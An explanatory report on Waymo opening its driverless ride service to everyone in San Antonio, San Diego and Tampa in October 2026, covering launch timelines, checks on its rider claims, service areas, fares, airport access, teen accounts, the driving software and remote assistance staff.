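# Waymo's opening of fully autonomous rides to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa

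## What did Waymo open on October 14, 2026?

Waymo is a self-driving car company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. It began around 2009 as a secret Google project (Liedtke, 2024, *Waymo's robotaxis now open to anyone who wants a driverless ride*) and now runs a ride-hailing service in more than a dozen US cities. Passengers order a car through an app, much as they would with Uber or Lyft, and it arrives with nobody at the wheel.

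On October 14, 2026, Waymo opened its fully autonomous rides to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. It announced the change in *From the road* (2026), a column of short posts on its blog. Anyone in the three cities could now download the app and hail a car, and the service covered San Antonio's international airport. Waymo said it had welcomed "hundreds of thousands of riders" in these cities since starting there earlier that year. Much of the rest of the post consisted of endorsements from San Antonio's director of airports, a seniors' foundation in San Diego and an organisation for blind people in Tampa.

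On October 14, 2026, Waymo opened its driverless taxis in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to everyone by ending the waiting list, a change CultureMap San Antonio reported for its city in *Waymo scraps San Antonio waitlist for self-driving robotaxi rides* (2026). Until then, only people Waymo had admitted from the list could ride. Commercial rides had started in San Antonio on February 24, at the same time as in Dallas and Houston, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026). San Diego and Tampa followed on September 1, the day Waymo published *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

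Engadget's September 1 article, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, explains that Waymo would gradually let in people who had signed up, ahead of everyone else. The headline is true only in that limited sense, and readers may well have thought that the rides were already open to everyone.

### The basic terms

A robotaxi is a fully autonomous car that carries paying passengers. "Fully autonomous" means that no human drives the car, either from the driver's seat or remotely. Waymo employs staff who remotely answer queries from the car's software, but the car keeps driving itself while they answer. The Waymo Driver is the company's name for the sensors, computers and software that drive the car.

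Before a city gets to that point, a trained Waymo employee called an autonomous specialist sits at the wheel during testing, watches the system drive and can take over. On July 8 Waymo announced that its cars in San Diego, Tampa, Denver and Las Vegas would soon run without specialists, at first carrying only Waymo employees.

Members of the public join through an interest list, which most news reports call a waitlist. They download the app, sign up and wait for an email or notification, which lets Waymo admit them at a pace its cars can handle. Dallas Innovates' *The Waitlist Is Over*, citing TechCrunch, notes that the company uses such a list in every new market. When San Francisco opened to everyone in June 2024, Waymo (2024) counted nearly 300,000 sign-ups, equal to more than a quarter of the city's population, though some of those people lived elsewhere. The list delays residents and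 nearly shuts out visitors, since someone in town for a weekend cannot wait weeks for an invitation. Waymo made a point of mentioning tourists when it dropped the list in Dallas.

The service area is the mapped part of a city where the cars pick people up and drop them off, so anyone in San Diego could ride, but only within that area. Waymo redraws these boundaries often. On October 27, less than two weeks after the opening, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Waymo was extending the San Diego area north to La Jolla, adding University City and Clairemont.

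### From first riders to open access

San Diego and Tampa went from their first public riders to open access in 43 days. Other cities Waymo launched in 2026 took much longer. The dates for Dallas come from Waymo's *From the road* (2026) entry of August 4, those for Houston from a similar post on August 20, and those for Nashville from one on June 25.

| City | First public riders | Open to everyone | Time between |
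|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville | April | June 25 | 8 to 12 weeks |
| Dallas | February 24 | August 4 | 23 weeks |
| Houston | February 24 | August 20 | 25 weeks |
| San Antonio | February 24 | October 14 | 33 weeks, about 12 of them in service |
| San Diego | September 1 | October 14 | 6 weeks |
| Tampa | September 1 | October 14 | 6 weeks |
| Denver | September 1 | Not part of the October 14 opening | – |

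Waymo suspended its San Antonio service in April after floodwater swept away one of its empty cars (FOX 4, *Waymo temporarily suspends San Antonio operations after vehicle swept away by floodwaters*, 2026), and restarted it only in September. The city opened to everyone about four weeks later. So although San Antonio had the longest wait of the group by the calendar, its residents had seen only about half as much service as Dallas residents had when their list ended.

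Waymo's announcement didn't explain why it moved so much faster in San Diego and Tampa, where public service was six weeks old when the waiting list ended. The company may have become quicker at launching in new cities, or it may have had shorter waiting lists to clear. It admitted nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston before opening to everyone, but only "tens of thousands" in Nashville, where the wait was much shorter, and it reported tens of thousands of sign-ups in each of the September cities. But a city that keeps its list for longer will also admit more people from it, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it appears.

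Waymo started service in Denver on the same day as in San Diego and Tampa but did not open it to everyone with them on October 14. By Waymo's description, Denver's waiting list was no shorter. Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people were waiting, with invitations sent on a rolling basis, and that the service area covered 60 square miles. Prentzel (2026), in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, described the same gradual admission. The cars were still running there in late September, when a reporter for the public radio station KUNC took a ride for Paterson (2026), *Waymo has arrived in Denver*. Waymo left Denver out of its October 14 post without giving an explanation or a date. It is unclear whether the city has since opened to everyone.

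### Did "hundreds of thousands" ride?

Waymo has not broken down its rider figure by city or said how it counted riders. Multiplying the number of cars by the daily trips per car and the days of service gives a rough check on the figure.

San Diego and Tampa each had 43 days before the opening. San Antonio had 56 days between February 24 and the suspension, plus about 28 after the restart, for a total of about 84. One car in each city would therefore have operated for a combined total of about 170 days.

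Waymo does not disclose how many cars it has in each city. Bloomberg estimated the numbers as of September 1, and *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces its table, which lists "dozens" of cars in each of the three cities. This presumably means 50 or fewer, since the same table lists "more than 50" for Houston and Orlando. Government Technology also reported dozens of cars for the San Antonio launch in February.

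The best evidence on trips per car comes from California, where Waymo has to report its rides to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger service in autonomous vehicles. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives 1,528,823 rides for September, or about 51,000 a day. Bloomberg's table lists at least 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so each car made around 24 trips a day.

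That rate is probably too high for a new city. Waymo says it gives "over half a million" rides a week across all its cities. Subtracting California's 357,000 leaves about 143,000 for the other 1,700 or so cars, or 12 trips per car per day. Both rates are approximate because the fleet sizes and the national ride total are minimums, but they make a sensible range.

| Cars in each city (assumed) | Total trips at 12 per car per day | Total trips at 24 per car per day |
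|---|---|---|
| 24 | 49,000 | 98,000 |
| 36 | 73,000 | 147,000 |
| 50 | 102,000 | 204,000 |
| 100 | 204,000 | 408,000 |

"Hundreds of thousands" should mean at least 200,000. With 50 cars in each city, all as busy as those in San Francisco and Los Angeles, the three cities would barely have reached that number. With fewer or less busy cars, they would have fallen well short. The fleets may have grown between September 1 and mid-October, and 100 cars in each city would be enough even at the lower rate.

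All of this assumes that a "rider" is a trip, but Waymo's usage suggests that it is a person. When Los Angeles opened in November 2024, Waymo (2024) mentioned nearly 300,000 people on the waitlist and, separately, the hundreds of thousands of paid trips that riders had taken. In Dallas, it referred to riders "from our interest list". Dallas Innovates also took riders to be people and reported the Dallas number as 150,000 customers.

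If "riders" means separate people, the October claim is hard to believe. Dallas, with about 100 cars over 161 days, gained roughly nine new riders per car per day. Houston, with a little over 50 cars over 177 days, gained about eleven. At those rates, 50 cars in each of the three October cities would have brought in roughly 80,000 to 95,000 people, and Waymo would have needed more than 100 cars in each city to reach 200,000. A new service carries a larger share of first-time riders, which would raise these totals somewhat but probably not double them.

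Waymo may have counted passengers each time they got into a car, so a couple going out to dinner and back would count as four riders. If the average trip carried 1.5 people (an assumption, not a Waymo figure), 200,000 riders would take about 133,000 trips, which 33 busy cars in each city could have handled. The claim is therefore plausible as a count of boardings but doubtful as a count of different people. Nobody outside Waymo can currently confirm which it counted. Even in San Diego, where the company must file data with the state, the public version has the trips for each neighbourhood blacked out.

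### Waymo's network in December 2026

If each of the three cities has at most 50 cars, together they account for under 4 percent of Waymo's fleet. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), citing a report in Semafor, put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put it at 4,000 to 4,500. The fleet had not grown much since May, when Waymo issued a recall that covered nearly 3,800 vehicles (Texas Public Radio, 2026). Semafor's sources also described a target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would have meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

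The official number of rides has hardly changed since late March either. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, it rose from 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in late March 2026. On November 17 a Waymo spokesperson still said only "over half a million", and Alphabet gave no weekly figure on its July or October earnings calls. Actual ridership has probably risen a little since the spring. Hubbard found that California ridership was weak in July and August, then reached a record in September, about 8 percent above the previous weekly peak in April.

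Half a million rides a week is about 2.2 million a month. Herger's much higher estimate of 4 million a month is almost certainly wrong. He scaled it up from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, but the state's figures show only about 1.5 million in September for all of California, including Los Angeles. The 1.4 million therefore appears to be a statewide number mislabeled as a Bay Area one.

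Waymo counted 14 cities on September 1, but no two lists seem to agree. Herger gives 13, 14 and 15 on a single page. The figure of 15 counts San José separately, while Waymo includes it in the San Francisco Bay Area. It is also unclear what service a city must have to be counted. Las Vegas had employee rides planned in July but was still collecting names from the public in August, so it is not among the 14. Denver is included, although it was not open to everyone on October 14. San Antonio also seems to have stayed in the count during the months when it had no service.

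Waymo itself added to the confusion in July, when it described a network of "over 10 cities" where anyone could download the app and hail a car. At the time, it was still admitting riders from its lists in Dallas and Houston and was carrying no passengers in San Antonio.

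## Where can riders go, and on what terms?

Riders in all three cities get much the same service. They use Waymo's own app to book rides at any hour within the central part of the city. Only San Antonio has airport rides. Teenagers can ride alone in San Antonio and Tampa, but not in San Diego.

| | San Antonio | San Diego | Tampa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service area at launch | About 60 square miles | About 40 square miles, since extended | Nearly 50 square miles |
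| Hours | 24/7 | 24/7 | 24/7 |
| Freeways | Not at launch | Not at launch | Not in the launch plan |
| Vehicle at launch | Jaguar I-PACE | Ojai | Ojai |
| Fares | "Comparable" to Uber and Lyft | – | – |
| Average wait | – | – | – |
| Airport rides | Yes | None announced | None announced |
| Minimum age to ride alone | 13, with a teen account | 18 | 13, with a teen account |

### Service areas, roads and cars

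San Antonio started with the largest area. Axios' *Waymo launches driverless car service in San Antonio* (2026) put it at roughly 60 square miles, including downtown and nearby neighborhoods such as Pearl, Southtown, Alamo Heights and Government Hill. Five weeks later, KSAT's *Waymo expands service in Alamo City with San Antonio International Airport transportation* (2026) described an area of more than 60 square miles that ran from North Star Mall down to the rodeo fairgrounds and included the River Walk, the Alamo and the convention center.

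Waymo's post on the September launches didn't give the sizes of the service areas, so the figures for the other two cities come from local news. A Times of San Diego (2026) reporter took a ride in August, before Waymo had released its map, and described a zone of about 40 square miles. It stretched along the coast from Pacific Beach to most of Point Loma, and inland through Mission Valley, Uptown and downtown, with Barrio Logan at its southern end. In March, a blog post, *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026), had reported that Waymo had no immediate plans to serve La Jolla. Waymo extended service there in late October, eight weeks after San Diego's first public rides.

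In Tampa, the cars serve just under 50 square miles, from Westshore and Hyde Park across to Water Street and Ybor City, according to FOX 13's *Waymo driverless robotaxi service launches in Tampa*. Riders can also get to the city's football stadium, its hockey arena and the Yankees' spring training ground. Waymo is testing across the bay in Pinellas County and hopes to expand into St. Petersburg.

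San Antonio has about 500 square miles of land, San Diego about 325 and Tampa about 115. Waymo's initial service areas were therefore equal to about an eighth of the land in San Antonio and San Diego, but more than two-fifths in Tampa. The service is of little use to people who commute from the outer suburbs.

The cars run around the clock in all three cities, according to Waymo's *Where you can go*. Waymo doesn't keep that page fully up to date. In November the page still described Houston as gradually adding riders, three months after the service there had opened to everyone. But its entries for San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa reflect the October opening, so the hours are probably right.

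None of the three services offered freeway trips at launch. Axios and Times of San Diego reported that the cars would stay off freeways at first. In Tampa, a Waymo representative told county transportation planners in May to expect only surface streets, according to Citizen Portal's *Waymo tells Hillsborough TPO it is mapping Tampa, cites safety record* (2026), an AI-written summary of the meeting.

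Waymo offers freeway trips to riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and to some riders in Miami. It posts such changes in the *Announcements* list on its help site, which had no freeway notice for San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa as of late November. Longer trips take more time without freeways. For the trip of about eight miles from downtown San Antonio to the airport, a taxi driver would normally take US 281, while a Waymo presumably still takes city streets.

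Waymo's first cars in San Antonio were Jaguar I-PACEs, electric SUVs that it fits with its own equipment. San Diego and Tampa started with the Ojai, which Waymo called its "newest vehicle platform". Zeekr, a Chinese brand, builds the Ojai, which looks like a small minivan and carries the sixth generation of the Waymo Driver. Passengers in an Ojai can ask Google's Gemini assistant to change the cabin temperature or answer questions about something along the route.

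### Fares and waiting times

Waymo has not published a list of fares for any of the three cities, but its spokesperson Chris Bonelli told Axios in February that San Antonio fares would be "comparable" to those of Uber and Lyft.

Riders see the price before they book. In a 2023 notice to San Francisco riders, Waymo said it bases the price on the most direct route and does not charge more if the car takes a detour. It also warned that prices could be higher at busy times, such as nights and weekends. Axios pointed out that Waymo has no drivers to attract with bonuses, which can cause price swings on other apps. Waymo still raises prices when too many people want a car at once.

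The best price comparison comes from San Francisco, where Obi, a company that compares ride-hailing prices, looked at about 90,000 ride offers in April 2025 and another 94,000 the following winter. *Waymo Comes to San Diego* gives the averages:

| Average price in San Francisco | April 2025 | November 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |

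Waymo's premium over Uber fell from 31 percent to 13 percent, mostly because Uber's average price rose by $1.89. Waymo's fell by 74 cents. These prices leave out tips, which Waymo riders don't pay, so an Uber passenger who tips 13 percent spends as much as a Waymo passenger. A Waymo cost about $9.50 more than an Uber at peak times but only a dollar or two more than its rivals at 5 a.m.

The blog post predicts that San Diego riders will pay 10 to 20 percent more than they would with Uber or Lyft. This is a guess based on the San Francisco figures, made before the San Diego service began. A premium of that size might also be what Bonelli meant by "comparable".

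Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, put Waymo's fares at $1.36 to $1.43 a mile in mid-2026, far below what Obi found. Obi's figure for trips of roughly three to six miles was $3.50 a kilometer, or about $5.60 a mile. Electrek's figure may be the amount Waymo adds per mile on top of a base fare, or it may come from cheaper cities. Either way, it isn't a reliable basis for estimating the cost of a ride across Tampa.

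There are no published waiting times for the three cities either. In San Francisco, Obi found an average wait of 5.7 minutes for a Waymo, compared with 4.2 for a Lyft and 3.3 for an Uber. Waits in the new cities could easily be longer because Waymo has so few cars there. In September, CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported a "few dozen" cars. If that meant 36, there would have been one car for every 1.7 square miles, even if none were occupied or charging.

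Waymo Premier, an invitation-only membership with a monthly fee, offers priority pickups to shorten waits. Waymo did not specify in its notice which cities have this benefit.

### Airports

Waymo began serving San Antonio International Airport on March 31, 2026, five weeks after it launched in the city. Anyone it had already admitted in San Antonio could use the airport service. The company told KSAT that it was the first fully autonomous ride service to reach a Texas airport.

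The airport rides had run for about three weeks when Waymo suspended all its San Antonio rides because of the April flood. CultureMap San Antonio incorrectly placed the flood "just a few days" after the airport launch. On September 17, *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers after flood waters swept away* (Karlis, 2026) reported that service in the city had resumed. It is unclear whether airport trips resumed at the same time, but they were available to everyone from October 14.

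At San Antonio's airport, the car drops departing passengers at the curb outside Terminal A or B. Arriving passengers go to the rideshare zone on the Arrivals level, which Uber and Lyft also use, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Self-driving car service Waymo launches rides to San Antonio airport*. Waymo's own notice appears to allow pickups at the Departures curb as well, so it is sensible to follow whatever the app shows on the day.

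Waymo has not mentioned a permit or an airport fee in its announcements. The city of San Antonio runs the airport, and its director of airports publicly welcomed the service in October, so the city and Waymo presumably have an agreement. Airports commonly charge ride-hailing companies for each trip. If San Antonio does, Waymo may pass the charge on in the fare, but it has not published a fare breakdown.

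Waymo has not announced service at the main airport in San Diego or Tampa. San Diego's airport lies between downtown and Point Loma, with Waymo's service area on both sides. Tampa International is next to Westshore, which is in the Tampa service area. Visitors flying into either city have to leave the airport some other way, but can use Waymo for the rest of their trip.

The decision in San Diego is largely up to the San Diego County Regional Airport Authority, which runs the airport. The Hillsborough County Aviation Authority runs Tampa International. Neither is a city transit agency, which matters for the ban proposed in San Diego.

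In January 2026, the board of the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxis, backed an outright ban on Waymo at San Diego's airport. The ban was part of a wider vote against Waymo expanding without local oversight, according to *Waymo Comes to San Diego*. MTS does not run the airport, so its vote could only put pressure on the airport authority. There is no sign that the authority adopted the ban, but Waymo has not started service there.

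The lack of airport service in San Diego does not prove that the ban succeeded. Times of San Diego reported before the launch that there would be no airport access "in the early going", which sounds more like a delay than a refusal. Waymo was also slow to add airport rides in Nashville, where it took its first public riders in April but began airport rides about five months later, at first for only a limited number of people. By early December, riders in San Diego had been waiting for three months.

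### A trip from start to finish

To go from Balboa Park to Ocean Beach in San Diego, for example, a rider downloads the Waymo app, sets up an account with a payment method and enters the destination. The app shows the price, and the rider can request a car right away or choose a pickup time. Riders in all three cities book through Waymo's app, while those in Austin and Atlanta book Waymo cars through Uber.

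The pickup point may be a few minutes' walk away. A setting called "Minimize walking time" can shorten the walk, though Waymo warns that it won't always remove it. The app shows where the car is, and once it arrives, the rider unlocks the doors with a button on the phone. Riders who turn on Bluetooth can have the doors unlock as they approach.

The car usually waits up to five minutes, with a countdown in the app, but it may have to move sooner on a busy road. Waymo does not let people order a car for someone else, and account holders must stay with their guests for the whole trip. A woman in Tampa who wants a Waymo to collect her elderly father must therefore go along, unless he has his own account.

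Everyone has to wear a seat belt, and the car detects when someone isn't wearing one. When the Times of San Diego reporter fumbled with hers during the August ride, the car stopped until she had fastened it. It also stopped briefly for a man who stepped into a crosswalk, but the rest of the trip was uneventful. A Waymo employee hosted the ride, so it was a demonstration rather than an ordinary booking.

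Riders can change the destination during the trip, and the app shows the new price. They can also add up to four stops for a small fee. At each stop they can stay in the car for up to five minutes or get out for up to 30. Anyone who gets out should take their belongings, because a different car will come for the next part of the trip.

If something goes wrong, passengers can contact Waymo's support staff at any hour. These staff are separate from the remote workers who help the cars. They sometimes contact passengers first. When the San Diego reporter stayed in the car talking with her host for a few minutes after her ride ended, someone asked over the speakers if everything was all right. She thought this was an excellent feature, particularly for women.

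A passenger who wants to get out early can use the car's screen to make it pull over. If the car stops in an awkward place at the destination, the passenger can tap once in the app or on the screen to make it pull ahead and look for another spot nearby.

Waymo charges riders who leave a mess. Its cleaning notice set the fee at $50 for riders who report it and $100 for a first offense they don't report, with higher charges after that. Smoking doesn't qualify for the lower fee. Waymo keeps lost property for 10 days but doesn't keep umbrellas, bottles or food.

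### Who can ride alone

An adult can ride alone in any of the three cities. For teenagers, the rules depend on the state.

Waymo introduced teen accounts in San Antonio on December 2, 2026, according to Dutta's *San Antonio teens can now open their own Waymo accounts* (2026). Tampa, Dallas, Houston, Miami and Orlando got them the same day, according to *Waymo开放青少年Robotaxi服务 家庭用户成增长关键* (2026), a brief on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The accounts let people aged 13 to 17 ride without an adult. Waymo first tried teen accounts in Phoenix in the summer of 2025, with a minimum age of 14, and extended them to Nashville this September.

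A parent or guardian sends the invitation from their own Waymo account and can link up to five teenagers. The teenager needs a smartphone and a Google account, and Waymo warns that under-18s can't use school-provided Google accounts. The app also doesn't work on phones made for children. Parents must add a credit card. They receive a receipt for every trip but see the car's progress only if the teenager shares it.

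Teenagers can bring guests aged 13 or over, up to a total of four people in the car. If there is a problem, support staff contact the teenager, may bring the parent into the call, and can send another car to finish the trip. Children under 13 and teenagers without a teen account must ride with an adult. Parents of small children must bring and fit their own car seat or booster.

San Diego has no teen accounts because California does not allow unaccompanied minors in autonomous cars, Claims Journal (2025) reported in July. Waymo said then that it might seek to offer the accounts in California as the rules changed, but its list of eligible cities still included none in the state after the December launch. The restriction depends on where the ride takes place, so a 16-year-old who can ride alone in San Antonio needs an adult in San Diego.

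Some California families ignore the rule. A San Francisco mother told a reporter that her 14-year-old daughter took a Waymo about once a week and that this was normal among her friends, according to Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult*. The mother wanted her daughter to have a way home from volleyball practice and slumber parties when she couldn't drive her. She would not give her name because she feared Waymo would close her account.

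## How does the car drive itself, and how is a new city prepared?

Throughout a trip, the Waymo Driver repeatedly collects data from its sensors, works out where the car is, predicts what everyone nearby will do, and picks a path and a speed. Nearly all the public information about this process comes from Waymo, which describes the design in some detail in its posts but rarely reports how well each part performs.

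### Sensors and maps

Lidar sends out laser beams and uses the reflections to build a 3D picture of the street, day or night. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says lidar has "millimeter precision", but in a February post on its newest equipment, Waymo (2026) claimed only "centimeter-scale" accuracy, which is still enough to detect a car door opening.

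Lidar cannot tell a red light from a green one, so the car also needs cameras to read signals and signs. Cameras have trouble with glare, darkness and dirty lenses. Radar measures how fast things are moving and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The car also has microphones, which can often detect an ambulance's siren and the direction it is coming from before the ambulance is in view.

When it unveiled this equipment, Waymo (2024) said the sensors had a range of up to 500 meters, about a third of a mile. A car approaching at 40 mph would take 28 seconds to cover that distance. On city streets, buildings and parked trucks often block the sensors' view at much shorter distances.

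The car also needs to know exactly where it is. GPS can be off by several feet, enough to put the car in the wrong lane. Before Waymo opens in a city, it therefore makes a detailed map of the streets, including lanes, crosswalks and traffic lights. The car finds its position by matching live sensor data to this map, according to Automotive Dive.

Waymo calls the map a "prior", meaning a starting assumption that new evidence can overrule. If a road crew has closed a lane since the last update, the car should go by what its sensors detect. Waymo says the map lets the onboard computer concentrate on what has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The drawback is that Waymo has to map every city first and then keep the map up to date.

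### An unprotected left turn

Suppose an Ojai in San Diego has to make an unprotected left turn, which means crossing oncoming traffic without a green arrow, at a busy intersection. The steps below follow Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), but the distances and times are only examples.

First, the software combines the data from all the sensors into a single description of the scene. The cameras show a green light with no arrow. Lidar places an oncoming car 300 feet away, and radar puts its speed at 40 mph. A pedestrian is standing on the far corner, next to the crosswalk the Ojai will cross as it leaves the intersection.

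Waymo's software then predicts what others on the road might do. At its current speed, the oncoming car will arrive in about five seconds, but it could slow down to turn or speed up to beat a yellow light. The pedestrian may stay put or step off the curb.

The software then generates a trajectory, which sets the Ojai's path and speed by specifying where it will be at each moment. If the turn takes four seconds, going now would leave a margin of only one second, so the Ojai should wait. The next car is 600 feet away, which gives the Ojai ten seconds, enough to finish the turn unless the pedestrian starts to cross. The Ojai would then have to stop halfway through, with its side exposed to oncoming traffic. The plan therefore has to account for both the car and the pedestrian before the Ojai starts to turn.

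Finally, separate onboard software checks the trajectory against traffic law and the car's physical limits. It is supposed to block any trajectory that breaks the law, exceeds those limits or risks a collision. If the trajectory passes, the Ojai starts to turn. The process continues with new sensor data, so the trajectory can still change if the oncoming car speeds up.

Waymo has added a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text together, to help with scenes that require more than judging speeds and distances. The model, trained using Google's Gemini, can help the car interpret a police officer's hand signals, or turn around when a vehicle is on fire ahead even though the lane beside it is clear. Waymo says such models are too slow to control a car in real time, so they advise the faster software that does.

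### Can one AI model do it all?

Some of Waymo's competitors rely on a single "end-to-end" AI model, which turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that this is risky because even the best models "still hallucinate". Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, a wrong driving command moves the car before anyone can ask for another.

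The two approaches differ less than Thirumalai suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo's vision-language model closely resembles the systems that Tesla and the British company Wayve describe. Waymo also trains the parts of its main model together, so training can use an error in the final path to correct the earlier stages too. But the model also produces an explicit list of objects and lanes as an intermediate step, which other software can check.

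Waymo's case for its design depends heavily on that checking software, which is partly AI and so can presumably make mistakes too. Waymo doesn't say in either of its technical posts how often the software blocks a plan or lets a bad one through.

### Training in simulation

The Waymo Driver learns much of its judgment about gaps and pedestrians in simulation. Waymo first trains large AI models, then uses them to train smaller ones that can run in the car. Another Waymo program, called the Critic, checks real and simulated driving for mistakes, such as breaking a traffic law or braking too hard. The Driver gradually improves through rewards and penalties in simulation.

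In Waymo's simulator, other traffic reacts to the simulated Waymo. Replaying a recording of a real street is not enough, because the recorded car behind would carry on as before if the Waymo braked. Engineers can also change the weather or the time of day with a text prompt. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a system that generates artificial camera and lidar images of rare events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way.

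Waymo builds the Driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying AI model, so all three could share a blind spot, even though Waymo says the Critic keeps the Driver from "grading its own homework". Real driving is the best way to find such blind spots, and Waymo says simulation can't replace it.

### Which cars run in the three cities?

Waymo has the 5th and 6th generations of the Waymo Driver in service, and is preparing a third vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5.

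| | Jaguar I-PACE | Ojai | Hyundai IONIQ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Driver | 5th generation | 6th generation | 6th generation |
| Cameras | 29 | 13 | – |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 | – |
| Radars | 6 | 6 | – |
| Launch vehicle in | San Antonio | San Diego, Tampa | None of the three |

The newer system has 42 percent fewer sensors, according to Electrek's calculation. Waymo says it still outperforms the old one because its 17-megapixel cameras have higher resolution and its radar works better in rain and snow. It also costs less, though Waymo hasn't said how much less. The savings matter because Waymo plans to build tens of thousands of cars a year at its factory near Phoenix.

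The Ojai is built by Zeekr, which belongs to the Chinese carmaker Geely, and Waymo adds its own driving system. eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* describes Geely's role. In May, Waymo (2026) said the Ojai has braille labels and a handle built into the seat for passengers who need support getting in and out.

*Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch in San Diego* (Aere, 2026) included a photograph of an Ojai parked in Balboa Park on August 20. The evidence for Ojais in Tampa is slightly weaker because it comes from Waymo's September announcement, while Electrek named only Denver and San Diego as Ojai cities. San Antonio may also have Ojais by now. CultureMap San Antonio illustrated its October article with a picture of one, though it could be a stock photo.

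The Hyundai IONIQ 5 is at an earlier stage. On July 8, Waymo (2026) said it had begun driving the car autonomously with a specialist at the wheel. There is no sign that the car carries riders in any of the three cities.

The Ojai is still new, and Waymo's commercial fleet had only about 300 when the company opened the vehicle to all its riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). Most of the miles behind Waymo's safety record therefore come from the older system, which San Diego and Tampa didn't use at launch.

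### Where and when the cars may drive

The operational design domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which the system is approved to drive. It can be far larger than the service area. On November 21, 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a domain that covered more of Northern and Southern California, along with Ojai (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*), but Waymo started with only about 40 square miles of San Diego.

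Waymo has to apply to the department again before it expands the domain in California. Narrowing it is simpler and doesn't require new driving software. The cars plan their routes on Waymo's map, so the company can keep them off a street by marking it as closed. It can also set a weather limit and stop sending out cars when the rain gets too heavy.

These limits take effect quickly and keep the car away from hazards, but they don't improve how it drives if it meets one. Waymo also has to know which roads are dangerous and when bad weather is coming. That was a serious problem in San Antonio, where floodwater carried off one of its cars in April.

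Waymo's software has a single operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive, according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo. The same limits may suit one city better than another. The domain might permit rain up to a certain intensity, for example, but one city may get much more of that rain than another. Tampa gets roughly five times as much rain in a year as San Diego.

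The expected number of crashes is the crash rate per mile multiplied by the miles driven, so when Waymo is unsure of the rate in a new city, it can limit the possible harm by driving fewer miles there. This may be one reason it launched with only dozens of cars in each of the three cities, although a shortage of Ojais could also explain the small fleets in San Diego and Tampa.

### When a car needs help

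In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how they use remote staff. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gave a detailed account in his reply to Markey (2026).

When a Waymo encounters something ambiguous, it sends staff a question, such as whether the car is empty and clean or how to get around an obstacle. The car usually solves the problem itself before anyone answers. When an employee does answer, it usually takes seconds, and the employee then moves on to another car.

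The car can reject a remote worker's advice or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's examples, a worker suggested a path that a cyclist was about to enter, and the car waited for the cyclist to pass before continuing.

Remote staff can't steer a Waymo through traffic. The closest thing to remote driving is a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with its wheels at a fixed angle. As of February, Waymo had never used this tool outside training. It would have had little use in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa, since none of them had freeway rides at launch.

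About 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any given time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one worker for every 43 cars. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that the fleet had grown to about 4,000 by September, so the ratio would have been one to 57 if Waymo hadn't added staff.

It is hard to believe that the staff secretly drive the cars. Waymo's fleet was covering more than 4 million miles a week, so each of the 70 people on duty would have had to average 340 mph around the clock to do all the driving.

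Seventy people may be enough when requests come in steadily, but many cars could need help at once during an event like the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. McNamara declined to say how often cars send requests or how often the answers change what a car does, calling that information a trade secret.

About half of the remote staff work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. The most experienced team, which handles crashes and talks to the police, works only in the United States. Waymo was the only one of the companies to use overseas staff for this work, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

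Workers in the Philippines need a valid local driver's license, a clean driving record and good English. Waymo trains them in American road rules, and all remote staff must requalify every six months. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited the program in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's recommended practice, McNamara reported.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between a car and staff in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. A car going 30 mph travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. That delay would seriously handicap someone steering from Manila, but it matters much less for someone answering a question. Markey had also asked for the worst-case delays, which McNamara did not provide.

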